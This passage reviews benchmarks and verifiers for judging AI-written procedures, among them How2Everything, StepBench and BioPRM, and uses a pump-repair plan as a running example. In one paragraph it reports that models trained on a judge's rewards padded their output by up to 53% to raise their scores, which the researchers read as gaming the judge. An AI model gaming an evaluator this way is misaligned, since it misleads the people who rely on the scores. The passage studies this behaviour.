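Many workflows that looked correct failed when they ran or produced the wrong result, so every model's resolve rate was lower than its pass rate. Some errors were invented connections. Kimi K2, for instance, linked two components that must not be joined according to the documentation, and the workflow could not run. Giving GPT-5.2 detailed guidelines, automatic repairs and up to five attempts raised its resolve rate by about six points.

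Even the resolve rate can overstate how well models do. If a workflow produces only a file, the published procedure checks that the file is the right type but doesn't check its contents. The benchmark also uses only 20 types of component, and the researchers expect models to do worse with more.

A pump plan is harder to run because someone has to take a pump apart. A trial would quickly show that there is no self-test mode, but bolts tightened to the wrong torque might hold for weeks before the cover leaks.

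### Looking for critical failures

When nobody can run a plan, researchers often ask a language model to judge it against a correct procedure. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) collected 351,000 procedures from 980,000 web pages and set aside 7,000 for testing. The model being tested receives the goal, a list of materials and the number of steps, and writes a procedure with exactly that many steps.

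The judge looks for a critical failure, meaning an omission, addition, contradiction or vagueness serious enough to prevent the goal or make the instructions unusable. In one example, the goal is to sell a share of a jointly owned flat. The reference procedure includes a 30-day wait, during which the other owners may decide to buy the share. The model's version leaves out the wait, so it fails.

In early trials, some annotators treated any difference from the reference as critical, while others missed obvious failures in fluent text. With better instructions and selected annotators, agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.59, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The final judge is an 8-billion-parameter model that Chang and colleagues trained on 73,000 judgments from GPT-5. It agreed with the majority of three people on 80.5% of 200 procedures, compared with 84.7% to 88.5% for individual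 annotators.

The researchers also used the judge's verdicts as a reward for training other models. Without a penalty for length, those models wrote up to 53% more text than the references and their scores rose sharply, which the researchers interpret as gaming the judge. Extra detail may raise a judge's scores whether or not it is true.

To see how much memory affects the scores, Chang and colleagues included the source web pages in a 7-billion-parameter model's training up to ten times. Its score rose from 14.0% to at most 17.3%, so memorising the pages helped only a little. They excluded procedures that depend on specific named things, so a repair for one particular pump would be a different kind of test.

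### Testing the parts of planning separately

*STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition of a critical failure but also tests separate planning skills. It turns each of 6,885 procedures from wikiHow, a website of how-to guides, into several tasks. The table gives the share of correct answers or acceptable plans for two of the 12 models tested.

| Task | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
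|---|---|---|
| Choose the last step from four options | 78.8% | 75.7% |
| Choose a missing step from four options | 78.2% | 73.6% |
| Find a step taken from a different procedure | 71.1% | 66.5% |
| Put shuffled steps in order | 58.7% | 63.0% |
| Write the next step | 77.0% | 79.7% |
| Write the whole plan | 84.5% | 92.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote acceptable plans for 92.1% of the goals but found the misplaced step in only two thirds of the procedures. So a model that writes good plans may still be a poor choice for checking them. On procedures of nine or more steps, GPT-5.6 Sol restored the exact order only 33.1% of the time. That test is strict, since swapping two steps counts as an error even when their order doesn't matter, as with cutting the pump's power and closing its valves.

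An 8-billion-parameter judge scored the last two tasks in the table. It agreed with the majority of three people on 82.5% of 200 plans, and on 84.8% of the plans the people found acceptable. If the 84.8% rate held for every model, a model that wrote only acceptable plans should score about 85%. The 92.1% score suggests either that the judge is more lenient with some models than with others or that the sample was too small to measure its error rate accurately.

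Rahmani and colleagues repeated the tests on 214 procedures that wikiHow published in 2026. After adjusting for subject and length, they found that the models identified incorrect steps about as often as before, but the models' rate of acceptable plans fell by an average of 16.2 points. Memory of the older articles could explain part of that fall. The researchers don't draw that conclusion, because they prepared the two sets differently and one set may be harder than the other.

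### Harmless fabrications and valid alternatives

If a pump plan included the fabricated step "Let the new seal settle for ten minutes before refitting the cover", the StepBench judge would probably accept it. The step names only real parts and does no damage, and the judge's instructions allow extra steps that are "neutral or practical".

A judge could fail the self-test, because the same instructions treat an unnecessary or confusing addition as a failure, or pass it as a sensible precaution. The judge must rely on the goal and the reference and use as little outside knowledge as possible, so it has no reason to check whether this pump has a self-test mode. These rules suit a benchmark that measures whether a plan achieves its goal. An auditor looking for fabricated steps needs a separate check for each addition, however harmless it seems.

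A reference procedure can also make the judge too strict. In one example from the judge's instructions, the reference recipe soaks red lentils for eight hours and steams them, while the model's version soaks them for 30 minutes and simmers them. The shorter soak is listed as a critical failure, although red lentils soften quickly when simmered. A judge might likewise reject a plan for the pump that drains the casing through a different plug from the one in the reference.

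References can contain mistakes too. When reviewers checked 200 StepBench procedures against the original articles, a majority of the reviewers approved the edited steps in 81.5% of cases. Chang and colleagues describe their references as an anchor for the judge rather than a perfect solution.

### Checking steps without a reference

*BioPRM* (Shao, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for biology protocols that is based on Llama 3.1 8B and receives only the request and the finished protocol. For each step, it combines the model's hidden state at the end of that step with the hidden state at the end of the protocol, and a simple classifier uses the result to estimate the probability of an error. The verifier can therefore use later steps to judge an earlier one.

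The researchers had a language model alter correct protocols to create four types of error. The table gives the verifier's F1 score for each type.

| Type of error | Equivalent in the pump plan | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | Heat the casing instead of draining it | 0.85 |
| Wrong object | Press on a cover gasket instead of the new seal | 0.72 |
| Wrong value | Tighten the bolts to 60 newton metres | 0.66 |
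| Unmet condition | Unbolt the cover while the casing is full | 0.60 |

The test set had 2,649 protocols with 11,701 steps, of which 1,342 contained an error. The verifier, BioPRM, found 70% of the errors, and 85% of its flags were correct. It found only 49% of the unmet conditions, which depend on how steps fit together. GPT-6 Luna, prompted without extra training, found 57% of all errors, but only 41% of its flags were correct. The comparison favours BioPRM because it was trained on the same kinds of artificial error.

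About 11% of the steps in the test were wrong. If 1% were wrong and the verifier's error rates stayed the same, only about 31% of its flags would be correct. The protocols had at most seven steps, and nearly all the faulty ones contained a single error. Mistakes that a model makes on its own may be harder to find.

Shao and colleagues did not count a difference from the source protocol as an error in itself. This allows valid alternatives, but it also makes the verifier unlikely to flag the ten-minute wait for the seal.

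### Five errors in the pump plan

The table shows how the checks would handle five possible errors: a self-test mode that doesn't exist, a torque of 60 instead of 40 newton metres, unbolting the cover before draining the casing, leaving out the draining step, and adding the ten-minute wait. The entries are inferred from how each check works, not from a test on real plans.

| Check | Non-existent component | Wrong value | Wrong order | Omission | Plausible unsupported addition |
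|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue lookup | Yes, if the catalogue is complete | No | No | No | No, if the parts it names exist |
| Step precision and recall | Yes | Only if matching includes values | No | Yes | Yes, but useful additions count against the plan too |
| Plan validator | Yes, as an undefined action | Only if a rule sets the value | Yes, if a precondition covers it | Yes, if a later step or the goal depends on it | Only if the action is undefined |
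| Trial run | Yes | Only if the effect shows during the trial | Usually | Usually | No, if it is harmless |
| Judge with a reference procedure | Uncertain | Usually, if the reference gives the value | Usually, if the order matters | Usually, if the step is essential | Rarely |
| Trained step verifier | Sometimes | Sometimes | About half the time | Sometimes, through a later step that depends on it | Rarely |
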